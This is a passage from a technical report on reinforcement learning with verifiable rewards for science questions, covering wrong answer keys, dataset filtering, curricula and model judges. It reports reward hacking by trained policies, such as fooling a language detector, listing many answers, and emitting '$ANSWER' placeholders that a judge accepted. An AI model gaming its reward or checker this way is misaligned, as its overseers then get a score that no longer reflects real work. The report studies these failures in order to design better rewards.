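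Systematic false negatives are usually safer because a policy earns more reward by avoiding them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at the start was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. This requires some way around the error, so a policy cannot learn a subject if the checker rejects every answer in it.

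Using the exact checker on one step in ten turned the plateaus into mere delays. The "python" collapse was harder to stop and needed the exact checker on every second step. Exact checking is easy for arithmetic, but designers don't have an exact checker for free-text science.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a chosen share of mathematics questions, so that right answers to those questions earned nothing and wrong ones earned full marks. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. J averaged over the questions is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the forecast of slower learning holds. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and the model learned nothing.

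Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. An earlier study by Shao and colleagues had done the same and found that a model trained entirely on such answers came within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. They then checked more fully, using language models and some reading by hand, and removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 questions with wrong keys. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these than when trained with correct keys. They found no safe share of wrong keys. The loss, averaged over several tests, grew steadily from 1.5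 points at 10% wrong keys to 9.8 at 100%.

The kind of error explains much of the disagreement. A flipped question rewards any of many wrong answers, so training doesn't consistently push the policy toward one of them. It does when the key is taken from the policy's own mistakes, because the reward then goes to one particular wrong answer that the policy already tends to give. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average training reward was about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with right ones, because the policy matched the wrong keys so easily. The policy also became less varied, and when given several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

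Even so, J does not fit these runs well. J is negative when the only rewarded answer to a question is wrong, so training only on wrong keys should have ended in collapse. Instead, the model finished level with or slightly below one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. It may have learned the answer format and the wrong answers to the training questions without carrying much of the error over to new ones. Random integer keys did more damage and left the model below its starting point, possibly because a policy rarely produces the chosen integer and GRPO reinforces a lone success in a group very strongly.

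The damage also depends on the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi survey, found that randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a drift penalty and without the usual clipping of updates. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

The effect also depends on whether the flips hit whole groups or single rollouts. In Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's study of code, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within two points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of single rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If eight rollouts are all right and the checker flips all eight rewards, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero. If it flips only one, that right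 answer gets a large negative advantage.

Qwen and Llama probably respond differently to wrong rewards because of what they had learned in earlier training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B on several kinds of task. On mathematics, where Qwen was already strong, it tolerated bad rewards and Llama did not. On some easier reasoning tasks that suited both models, both improved even with random rewards, and on hard logic puzzles neither gained much. Tolerance of bad rewards therefore depends on both the model and the task. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise notes that Qwen2.5's gains from noisy or random rewards did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Qwen's earlier training data may also have included some of the test problems, so its results on MATH-500 are poor evidence that noisy rewards are harmless.

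### What carries over to science

Almost all of this evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. So the exact numbers are unlikely to hold for free-text biology. But GRPO works the same way in any subject, so random errors will still weaken the signal, and a policy can exploit any false positive it learns to trigger.

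Exploitable errors are probably a bigger danger in science, because open-ended answers need a model judge, and a judge's mistakes tend to depend on the style of a response. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge that is right 81% of the time would normally have a J well above zero, so random errors don't easily explain the decline. Measuring J is still worthwhile because it can identify a useless checker, whose J is near zero, but someone also has to read the wrong answers that the judge accepted and look for a feature they share. A confident opening or a list of technical terms would be worrying, because a policy can produce either on any question.

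Wrong reference answers need separate treatment because they push training the same way every time the question comes up, whereas a random error may go the other way next time. If the key is wrong and the checker compares answers with it faithfully, every right answer fails, so b = 1 and J = 1 − a − 1 = −a, where a is now the share of wrong answers that match the key. If no rollout matches the key, J = 0 and the question only wastes compute. If some do, J is negative and training favors the wrong answer.

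An average over the dataset can hide this. In the last section's invented audit, 12% of the keys were bad. Suppose all of these are wrong and 30% of wrong answers match them, so that J is −0.30 on those questions. If J is 0.88 on the rest, the average is 0.88 × 0.88 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.74, which looks healthy even though the reward favors wrong answers on about one question in eight.

An incomplete key does less harm. In the energy-level example, the checker accepted one of three right answers and rejected the wrong one, so J was 1/3. The policy still learns a right answer, but slowly.

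It is less clear how far the damage spreads beyond the question itself. Isolated mistakes in answer keys for unrelated subjects may do little harm elsewhere. Keys that are wrong for a shared reason, such as a common misconception or a single model writing them all, could teach the policy to make the same kind of mistake on other questions. Keys written by a model similar to the policy are the most worrying, because they are likely to contain mistakes the policy already makes, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

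The closest evidence on real human errors comes from the sample of database queries mentioned earlier, in which 62% of the questions had errors. Zhu and Kang drew its 600 questions from a collection called BIRD and corrected the faulty ones. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separately corrected set. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm that adjusts the update for known error rates, but it gave no consistent improvement on BIRD, or on mathematics questions where they supplied the true rates. The algorithm assumes that errors are random, and a rate for the whole dataset doesn't identify which keys are wrong. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found in the literature for wrong reference answers was to check the answers again.

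## Preparing the questions and reference answers

Chen and colleagues built Dr. SCI from public datasets that came with answers, and used programs and language models, not experts, to remove questions that looked bad. These filters also change the share of remaining questions with wrong reference answers, and at least one filter probably raises it.

### Four sources

Dr. SCI combines four datasets, which differ mainly in who wrote the reference answers.

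| Dataset | Questions | Origin of the reference answers | Main weakness for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct-Verified | About 230,000 | People posted them on web pages | Covers only short answers |
| NaturalReasoning | 2.8 million, 1.15 million of them public | A model derived them from web documents | 18% are missing, and half run to ten words or more |
| MegaScience | 1.25 million | Models took them from textbooks or wrote them | Some trivial questions and malformed answers |
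| RaR-Science | About 23,000 | Earlier datasets | Small |

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the WebInstruct-Verified dataset from about 5 million questions and instructions that an earlier project had collected from sites such as StackExchange. They went back to the original pages and dropped every question without a clearly identifiable human answer. A language model then picked out about a million questions with short answers that were easy to check. Another model tried each question eight times. The team dropped questions it always solved because they were too easy, and questions it never solved because they were probably ambiguous or garbled. The remaining answers came from people rather than a model, though they can still be wrong.

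Yuan, Yu and colleagues used no human annotators for *NaturalReasoning* (2025). A model rated web documents for the reasoning they contained, wrote a new question from each of the best ones, and added a reference answer if the document supported one. To test these references, the team took 12,349 questions similar to those in GPQA and kept the 7,646 (62%) for which Llama-3.3-70B's answer matched the reference. A smaller Llama model scored 32.15% on GPQA Diamond when trained on the filtered set and 31.82% when trained on the full set. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the references are useful, but the difference is less than one question out of 198. Llama-3.3-70B may also have been wrong on some of the other 38%, so that figure isn't the references' error rate.

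About half of the dataset in *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) comes from university textbooks. The team converted 12,800 books to text and had a model extract questions and answers. Many of these were missing information or reasoning steps, so another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them using the book's text. A model trained on the resulting set averaged 58% on the team's tests, but only 13% when the team skipped the rewriting. An error in a question or answer can come from the book, the conversion, the extraction or the rewriting.

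The rest of MegaScience consists of 436,000 questions from NaturalReasoning and 173,000 from Nemotron-Science, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers. Dr. SCI's sources therefore overlap. Chen and colleagues also train their policy to imitate responses from several models, including a later version of R1. If both versions made the same mistake on a question, the policy would start reinforcement learning already inclined toward the wrong answer that the key rewards.

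The RaR-Science dataset comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in which two OpenAI models turned existing reference answers into 7 to 20 criteria per question. A criterion based on a wrong answer will often be wrong too. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports 22,917 questions in the released set, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports 18,333 in the training portion, or 80% of the total.

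### Cleaning and sorting the questions

Chen and colleagues first removed questions with empty or malformed reference answers. This step matters most for NaturalReasoning, where about 210,000 of the public questions have no reference answer. In MegaScience, they also found answers that were little more than broken typesetting code, and questions as easy as converting 1,929 meters to kilometers.

They then labeled each question by subject: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, computer science, economics, or "science" for anything else. They also separated verifiable questions from open-ended ones. For verifiable questions, they cut each reference answer to the shortest form that a program could check, which should mean fewer correct answers are rejected. They dropped open-ended mathematics because it led to overlong responses during training. The finished dataset has about 461,000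 verifiable and 545,000 open-ended questions.

While removing duplicates, the team found identical questions with different reference answers and resolved these by checking whether the answers were equivalent. This check can find a conflict but doesn't show which answer is right, and the description of the pipeline doesn't cover how the team chose. In a real conflict, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, so dropping the question or sending it to an expert would be safer.

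The next step was decontamination, the removal of training questions that also appear in the tests. The number of questions caught depends heavily on the method. Yuan and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words that their questions shared with four popular tests, and removed 0.026% of the questions. Fan and colleagues found the five most similar test questions for each training question and used a model to judge whether any was a paraphrase. This flagged about 66,000 NaturalReasoning questions, or 6% of the public set. Fan and colleagues checked against more tests, and their model may have flagged some questions that only shared a topic, but matching exact words is bound to miss rephrased questions. Chen and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with their own tests, but they don't name their method.

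Finally, they estimated each question's difficulty by having Qwen3-32B answer it eight times with its extended reasoning mode off. A rule checker graded answers to the verifiable questions, and a model judge graded the rest. They discarded 413,000 questions that Qwen solved all eight times, which left 1,006,701. They also had a model write a rubric for each open-ended question.

Before that last cut, the dataset had about 1.42 million questions. The public versions of the four sources add up to about 2.2 million, not counting the NaturalReasoning questions that MegaScience repeats. If the team started from those versions, the earlier steps removed roughly 800,000 questions.

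### What eight trial answers measure

A question that the policy always solves gives GRPO no training signal, so removing easy questions saves compute. But it also raises the share of questions with wrong keys, as the difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 1.42 million questions had wrong keys. If all 71,000 survived the cut, they would make up about 7% of the remaining million. However, if a wrong key reflects a mistake the model also makes, the model may match it every time, and the filter would then remove one of the more harmful kinds of question.

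The success rate also depends on the checker. One popular rule checker rejected more than half of the right answers on WebInstruct-Verified, as an earlier section described. If a checker can't handle the form of a question's key, the question can score 0 out of 8 even though the model solves it every time. A lenient model judge makes an open-ended question look easy, and the filter may then remove it.

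Eight answers are also a small sample. A question that the model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of scoring 8 out of 8, in which case the team would discard it. One that the model solves 20% of the time has a 17% chance of scoring 0.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied how repeatable such labels are, using a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) and 1,023 mathematics problems. They labeled a problem hard if the model's success rate was 10% or less, so a problem answered eight times was hard only if all eight answers were wrong. If the model answered every problem eight times in each of two rounds, they estimate that only 63% of the problems labeled hard in either round would be labeled hard in both. The figure rises to 73% with 16 answers per round, 80% with about 40, and 90% with about 242. These numbers would differ for other datasets,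 because they depend on how many problems lie close to the threshold.

The instability may do little harm to training. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of selecting hard problems, one of which removed five times as much usable training signal as the other. The trained models differed by less than a point, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Unreliable labels are a bigger problem when someone uses a score of 0 out of 8 as evidence about a particular question.

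### Making the questions multiple-choice

Another approach is to write questions from the start so that a program can check the answers. *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) produced 56,000 multiple-choice questions from open-access papers in *Nature Communications*. A language model read the text of each paper and wrote three questions with answers. The questions had to make sense without the paper. Simple filters removed questions that referred to a figure, a table or a detailed result. A model then reworded the rest, removed obvious clues and increased the number of choices, typically from four to ten.

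Next, models cast eight votes on the answer to each question. They had an extra option for "none of the above" or "unanswerable", and the team discarded questions for which most votes went to that option. The team sorted the remaining questions by how well the votes agreed with the original answer. During training, the policy received a reward of 1 for choosing the stored option and 0 otherwise. The team shuffled the options so that the policy couldn't memorize their positions.

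Two small Qwen models scored higher on three multiple-choice science tests after GRPO training on the questions where all eight votes matched the stored answer. The average score rose from 24.5% to 31.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 31.8% to 36.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format. In one run, a program could find a final answer in 89% of responses by step 5 and in about 95% by step 20. Accuracy kept rising after that, so the model must have learned more than the format.

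Having more answer options seems to have helped. Without the rewriting stage, which also reworded the questions, the smaller model averaged 28.8%. With ten options, a blind guess earns the reward only 10% of the time.

Supplying answer options makes a science question less open-ended. Liu and colleagues give the example of explaining why the number of species in a place has declined. To answer in free text, the policy has to think of possible mechanisms and weigh the evidence for each. When it is given options, it only has to recognize the best explanation or rule out the others, and it gets the same reward even if its reasoning is poor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may exploit superficial patterns in the choices.

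Their three science tests are also multiple-choice, so the gains may not carry over to free-text answers. The only result in another format is on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the smaller model's score rose from 55.5% to 57.0%. This gain is small, since repeated runs varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

Fan and colleagues have more direct evidence that multiple-choice training data has a drawback. They fine-tuned the same model on Nemotron-Science, which is largely multiple-choice, and on their own textbook questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the Nemotron version scored 62.9% and the textbook version 55.5%. On SciBench, which requires the model to calculate an answer, the Nemotron version scored 23.4% and the textbook version 44.1%. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the two datasets differ in other ways, including much longer responses in Nemotron. Still, the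 results show that a model that does well on multiple-choice science questions can be bad at producing answers itself.

### Choosing what to train on, and when

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tune their policy on responses from other models. To get varied reasoning, they select responses one at a time, always adding the one with the most four-word sequences not yet in the selected set. With 50,000 responses from reasoning models, this gave 139.6 million distinct sequences, compared with 78.2 million for random selection. The fine-tuned model scored 47.5% on GPQA Diamond, versus 43.8% with random selection, and stayed ahead after reinforcement learning, at 52.4% to 49.0%. But the rule doesn't adjust for length, so it favors long responses, and some of the gain may come from training on more text. It also doesn't check whether a response is correct. The free-text results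 are harder to interpret because the paper gives two scores, 24.6 and 16.3, for what seems to be the same fine-tuned model.

For reinforcement learning, a curriculum changes the training questions as the policy improves. It starts with questions that Qwen3-32B solved six or seven times out of eight and defers those the model solved five times or fewer. The policy produces eight rollouts per question. After each epoch, or pass through the active questions, the curriculum replaces every question on which the policy's average accuracy was above 90%. If the policy sees each question once per epoch, a question is replaced only when all eight answers are right, because seven out of eight is 87.5%. Such a question no longer produces a training signal.

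According to the paper's text, the replacements are the easiest deferred questions, but the formula selects the hardest ones, those with the smallest d, where d is the share of trial answers that were right. The formula probably should have "max" instead of "min", since the text also describes a gradual increase in difficulty. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed would go straight from questions with a success rate of at least 6 out of 8 to questions that Qwen never solved.

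Chen and colleagues compared the curriculum with three fixed selections, using only verifiable questions. The last column is their free-text version of GPQA Diamond.

| Training questions | Pool | Questions per epoch | GPQA Diamond | Free-text version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 46.2 | 14.5 |
| Random | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50.3 | 18.7 |
| Solved 0 to 6 times out of 8 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 52.4 | 19.2 |
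| Solved 0 to 4 times out of 8 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 51.7 | 17.4 |
| Curriculum | 100,000 | 13,100 | 51.9 | 18.3 |
| Curriculum, long version | 461,000 | 82,400 | 54.2 | 20.6 |

The shorter curriculum came close to the best fixed selection with 87% fewer questions per epoch, but it did not beat that selection on either test. On free text, it scored slightly below a random selection of questions. Its 1.6-point lead over random selection on GPQA Diamond amounts to about three questions out of 198, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

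The long version scored best, but it also drew on a pool more than four times as large, so the gain could come from the curriculum, the greater variety of questions or both. A fairer comparison would give a fixed selection the same 461,000 questions, but the table has no such run.

### Telling hard questions from wrong answers

A wrong key makes a question look hard, so a curriculum that moves toward harder questions may collect wrong keys. The experiment above doesn't test this inference, but the rule for replacing questions makes it plausible. The rule drops a question once the policy masters it, so a question with a wrong key stays unless the policy learns the wrong answer.

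Suppose 2% of the active questions have wrong keys at the start. In each epoch, the policy masters 20% of the sound questions, and 10% of their replacements have wrong keys. With 1,000 active questions, the first epoch replaces 196 of the 980 sound ones and adds about 20 wrong keys, doubling the total. By the tenth epoch, 18% of the active questions have wrong keys, even though only 10% of the incoming questions did. These numbers are invented, but any rule that removes only mastered questions will have this effect to some degree.

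The order in which deferred questions replace others also matters. Questions that scored 0 out of 8 enter last or not at all if the easiest go first, but they enter first if the formula is right. One of them is the archosaur question from the start of this report, which asks for inherited traits as if they were unique to the group, so its score may have little to do with how difficult the biology is.

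As the last section explained, a wrong key does real damage only if some rollouts match it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) sorts wrong keys into two types on this basis. In the ablation, the selection with success rates of 0 to 4 out of 8 would have had the highest concentration of wrong keys. Training on it still raised the GPQA Diamond score by 5.5 points, so wrong keys didn't overwhelm training on verifiable questions. The same run had the lowest free-text score of the five, but a gap of about a point is weak evidence of harm.

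The WildSci study comes closest to separating hard questions from faulty ones. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro rate 500 questions from each of their four groups, once for whether the question was answerable and once for difficulty on a five-point scale.

| How the eight votes compared with the stored answer | Unanswerable | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All matched | 3.4% | 40.8% |
| Most matched | 10.6% | 59.0% |
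| Most differed | 12.6% | 60.4% |
| No answer had a majority | 28.8% | 70.6% |

Both columns rise as agreement falls, so disagreement among models is a sign of both difficulty and defects. Even in the last group, Gemini considered 71% of the questions clear and answerable. But a clear question can still have a wrong key, which these ratings don't measure. Liu and colleagues also checked the keys against Gemini-2.5-Pro's own answers, but only in the first two groups, where it agreed with 96% and 80% of them. Wrong keys are most likely in the group where most votes differed from the key. Adding those questions to the training set made no clear difference to test scores.

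In mathematics, many problems that a policy never solves turn out to be sound. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) gave 98 such problems to five much stronger models, the best of which solved 59 with one attempt per problem. The original policy solved 78 at least once when its prompt included help based on the stronger models' solutions. If matching the key means that the key is right, at most 20 of the 98 had wrong keys. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 problems that had earned no reward during at least one of their training runs. In a later test with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

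The physics audit described earlier seems to show the opposite, since very few of GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures were its own mistakes. The model's strength probably explains most of the difference, though the subjects and checkers also differed. A weak model fails many sound questions because they are too hard for it, while a very strong model solves most of them, so the questions it still fails are largely defective. A policy's own failures are therefore weak evidence of errors in the key, and a much stronger model's failures are better evidence.

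The source datasets differ in whether they keep questions that a model never solved. Ma and colleagues dropped them. In one of their selection methods, Fan and colleagues had a model score responses from 0 to 10 and dropped questions with an average score below 1 as possible noise. Chen and colleagues kept them. Dropping all never-solved questions removes many wrong keys, but also the questions that could teach the policy something new. The questions that Dr. SCI took from WebInstruct-Verified have some protection against wrong keys, since a different model's answer had matched each key at least once.

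A team could instead give the never-solved questions to several stronger models without showing them the key. If one of them matches the key, the question is probably just hard and can stay. If they agree on a different answer, an expert should check the key. If their answers vary widely, the question may be very hard or ambiguous, and the team could leave it out until someone has read it. The models may make the same mistake, so experts should also check a sample of the questions that pass.

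The curriculum could also remove questions that earn no reward for several epochs, but it should not remove questions just because progress on them is slow. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard questions on which the policy barely improves during training, even though it sometimes gets them right. Chakma and colleagues re-examined such questions and found that the policy did improve on them, about a third as fast as on other hard questions.

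## Rewards that compare an answer with a reference answer

Rule checkers can grade only some questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that 60.3% of the problems in a large collection of school mathematics had a single number as the answer, compared with 45.4% of college exam questions from many subjects.

Designers have tried two replacements for the rule checker. One is a model judge that compares the answer with the reference and returns yes or no. The other measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after writing its reasoning, which requires no judge.

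### Training a small judge to copy a large one

Reinforcement learning requires grading many answers. Dr. SCI's training, for example, uses 1,024 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, so each step produces 8,192 rollouts to grade. Grading them all with a leading model would be slow and expensive, so some teams train a small judge model on a large model's verdicts.

Ma and colleagues built a judge by fine-tuning a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers and verdicts. Gemini had already answered every question eight times while they were filtering WebInstruct-Verified. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the short final answer extracted from the rollout, but not the reasoning. It writes a brief comparison and then "true" or "false". For example, it accepts "4.9 N·m" when the reference is "4.9 J". A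 rule checker rejected that answer, even though N·m and J are equal units of work.

The judge's verdict is only part of their reward. A rollout without a recognizable final answer gets −0.5. An accepted answer gets 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, with the penalty capped at 0.5. In one of their examples, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the answer is a full sentence that gives both pressures. The judge accepts the answer, but it would earn only 0.5 because it is so much longer than the reference. The policy therefore also learns to write answers of about the same length as the references.

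Su and colleagues trained a larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, on answers from a policy that was still in training. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, sampled four responses per question and kept all 160,000 verdicts. A policy in training produces some incomplete and badly formatted answers, so a judge trained on its output learns from such answers too. The trained judge receives the question, the reference and the last line of the response. It returns only yes or no, and its instructions are to answer no if the solution is unclear or incomplete.

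Since the verdict is a single word, the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" can also serve as the reward. Su and colleagues call this a soft reward. If the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.6 instead of 1.

GRPO can exaggerate small differences between soft rewards because it divides by the standard deviation of each group of answers. Suppose four equally good answers get 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. Their advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, as if the answers differed a lot in quality. Su and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which keeps such small differences small.

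### What the trained judges achieved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 120 steps, once with their judge and once with the Hugging Face rule checker. The model trained with the judge scored slightly higher on every test: 60.1% against 58.1% on MMLU-Pro, 39.4% against 37.9% on GPQA, 30.5% against 30.1% on SuperGPQA (another multiple-choice test), and 50.4% against 50.0% on mathematics.

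These gains look small next to the difference in recall. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the judge accepted 78.7% and the rule checker 22.2%. But false negatives mostly just slow training down, as explained earlier. The run with the rule checker leveled off on MMLU-Pro at around step 60 while the run with the judge kept improving, so longer training might have widened the gap. The three general tests are also multiple-choice, and a reward that handles free text better might help more on a free-text test.

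The 78.7% does not measure false positives. The sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

Su and colleagues report larger gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each of two collections and tested it on free-text answers. The table gives the accuracy for one of their three training algorithms, which is closely related to GRPO.

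| Source of the reward | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule checker | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72B judge, yes or no | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| 72B judge, soft | 62.4% | 30.6% |
| Trained 7B judge, yes or no | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| Trained 7B judge, soft | 62.9% | 30.0% |

The small judge did about as well as the large judge used to train it. This was due to the fine-tuning. In an earlier test on mathematics, using an ordinary 7B model as the judge led to only 58.8%, compared with 62.7% for the 72B judge. Soft rewards helped on the multi-subject questions with two of the three algorithms, but not the third.

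The gap between the rule checker and the judge grew with more training data. As the number of questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the many-subject test rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained judge and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule checker. The rule only tested whether a response contained the reference answer. A policy could exploit that by listing many possible answers, although Su and colleagues don't establish that this caused the decline. Their rule is also cruder than the mathematics checkers discussed earlier, so the comparison favors the judge.

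The test grader was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was also the teacher model for the small judge. A policy trained on the small judge's rewards may therefore have learned to give answers that the teacher also wrongly accepts. Su and colleagues compared the test grader with GPT-4o and found a Cohen's kappa above 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement this close makes a large grading error unlikely on ordinary answers, but two language models can share a weakness that a policy exploits.

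Su and colleagues made the many-subject free-text questions by removing the wrong options from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Some of the reference answers, like the key to the energy-level question, are probably incomplete without those options.

### A judge that accepted blanks

Chen and colleagues tried a yes-or-no judge on Dr. SCI's open-ended questions. They used Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning mode off, and prompted it without training it for the task. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the policy's boxed final answer. It compared the two answers in writing before giving a verdict.

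The policy's instructions were to end with a box containing the word ANSWER, "where ANSWER is your answer". Some rollouts left a placeholder such as "$ANSWER" in the box, and the judge accepted it. In an early experiment with 100,000 questions, the policy soon produced only placeholders, and training collapsed in less than one epoch.

The judge's written comparisons show how this happened. One question asked how animals perceive the world, and the reference answer was "through details". The candidate's box contained only "$ANSWER", but the judge quoted a complete sentence as the candidate's answer, identical to the reference, and concluded that the two matched. On a question about the nauplius, a larval stage of crustaceans, it made up a paraphrase of the reference as the candidate's answer and accepted it. The placeholder looks like a gap in a template, and the judge probably filled it with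 the nearest suitable text.

This error is very easy to exploit because the placeholder works on every question, requires no knowledge of science and turns up by accident before training has rewarded it. If the experiment used the same batch size as the later runs, a placeholder that occurs in one rollout in a thousand would appear about eight times per step. On a question where the other seven rollouts fail, an accepted placeholder gets an advantage of +2.65. An epoch of 100,000 questions is about 98 steps, so the policy learned to use the placeholder quickly.

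Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the judge would first check whether the answer was complete and meaningful, and reject strings such as "$ANSWER" and "X". Under the new prompt, the answer must also include every key point in the reference, and the judge must answer no when in doubt. A short program could have rejected empty boxes and known placeholders more reliably, before they reached the judge. Neither fix covers tricks that nobody has noticed yet. Training with this judge still left the policy worse than it started, as the comparison with rubric rewards in the next section shows.

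It is unclear whether the trained judges would have accepted the placeholder. Ma and colleagues trained their judge on Gemini's answers, which probably contained few blanks. Su and colleagues' judge has a better chance of recognizing a placeholder because they trained it on a policy's own output. A team could test its judge with little effort by giving it a few hundred empty, truncated and placeholder answers before training starts.

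### Two medical verdicts

Chen and colleagues give two further examples of mistakes the judge made after the repair. One question was about the medical definition of a leiomyoma. The policy answered "a benign neoplasm composed of smooth muscle cells", which is correct, since a neoplasm is a tumor. The reference answer contains the same definition and adds that leiomyomas usually occur in the uterus, skin or digestive tract, grow slowly, are non-cancerous and may or may not cause symptoms. The judge rejected the policy's answer for lacking these details, including "non-cancerous", even though "benign" means the same thing.

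The prompt and the reference share the blame for this. The question asks for a definition, but the reference contains a short encyclopedia entry, and the prompt tells the judge to require all the key points. A judge that followed these instructions to the letter might well reject the answer. (The written verdict also follows the steps of the earlier ones and skips the new check for completeness, so it may come from the old prompt.)

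The other question asks for the clinical significance of low hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and what conditions it might indicate. The policy named iron deficiency anemia, vitamin B12 or folate deficiency, and bone marrow disorders. The reference lists anemia, blood loss, chronic diseases and hemolysis (the destruction of red blood cells). The judge accepted the answer on the grounds that the first two conditions were types of anemia and that bone marrow disorders could count as chronic diseases. Chen and colleagues call this a false positive because, by their count, the answer covers only one of the reference's four conditions.

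By the judge's own instructions, they are right. The prompt requires every key point, and the answer mentions neither blood loss nor hemolysis.

The answer is harder to fault medically, since all three of its conditions can lower hemoglobin. The reference joins its four conditions with "or", and the question doesn't require a complete list, so a doctor could reasonably name others. The reference is also loose, because it lists anemia alongside three causes of low hemoglobin. Anemia essentially means having too little hemoglobin or too few red blood cells, so it restates the finding. Both the answer and the reference are incomplete, because neither explains the clinical significance, which was the first half of the question. Calling the answer wrong seems too harsh.

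The two verdicts are more worrying together than apart, because no single standard produces both:

| Standard | Leiomyoma answer | Hemoglobin answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must contain every point in the reference | Reject | Reject |
| Must be accurate and answer the question about as well as the reference | Accept | Accept |
| The judge's verdict | Reject | Accept |

The judge rejected the better answer, about leiomyoma, and accepted the weaker one, about hemoglobin. Making the prompt stricter or more lenient would fix only one of these verdicts. The underlying problem is that the reference doesn't distinguish required points from optional ones.

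Requiring every key point also encourages the policy to pad its answers. It can't predict which extra details the reference contains, so it can improve its chances by listing sites, symptoms, growth rates and anything else the reference might include. This padding would make the answer worse for a reader who asked for a definition.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that computes rewards without a judge. VeriFree lets the policy write its reasoning and stops it just before the final answer. The trainer then appends the reference answer and runs the policy once over the whole text to get the probability of each token in the reference. The reward is the product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the complete reference answer. Good reasoning should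 make the right answer more probable and therefore earn a higher reward.

The derivation starts from an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, a* for the reference answer and π for the probabilities that the policy assigns. Suppose an answer y earns 1 if it is identical to a* and 0 otherwise. The expected reward after the reasoning z is a sum over all possible answers:

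expected reward = Σ π(y | x, z) × [1 if y = a*, otherwise 0] = π(a* | x, z)

Every term except the one for a* is zero, so the expected reward equals the probability of the reference answer. Suppose some reasoning leads to the reference answer 30% of the time. An exact-match checker would reward that reasoning with 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness from sampling the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting updates vary no more than those from the checker, and usually less.

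The equivalence holds only if exactly one wording is correct. If several are correct, VeriFree behaves like a checker that accepts one and rejects the others.

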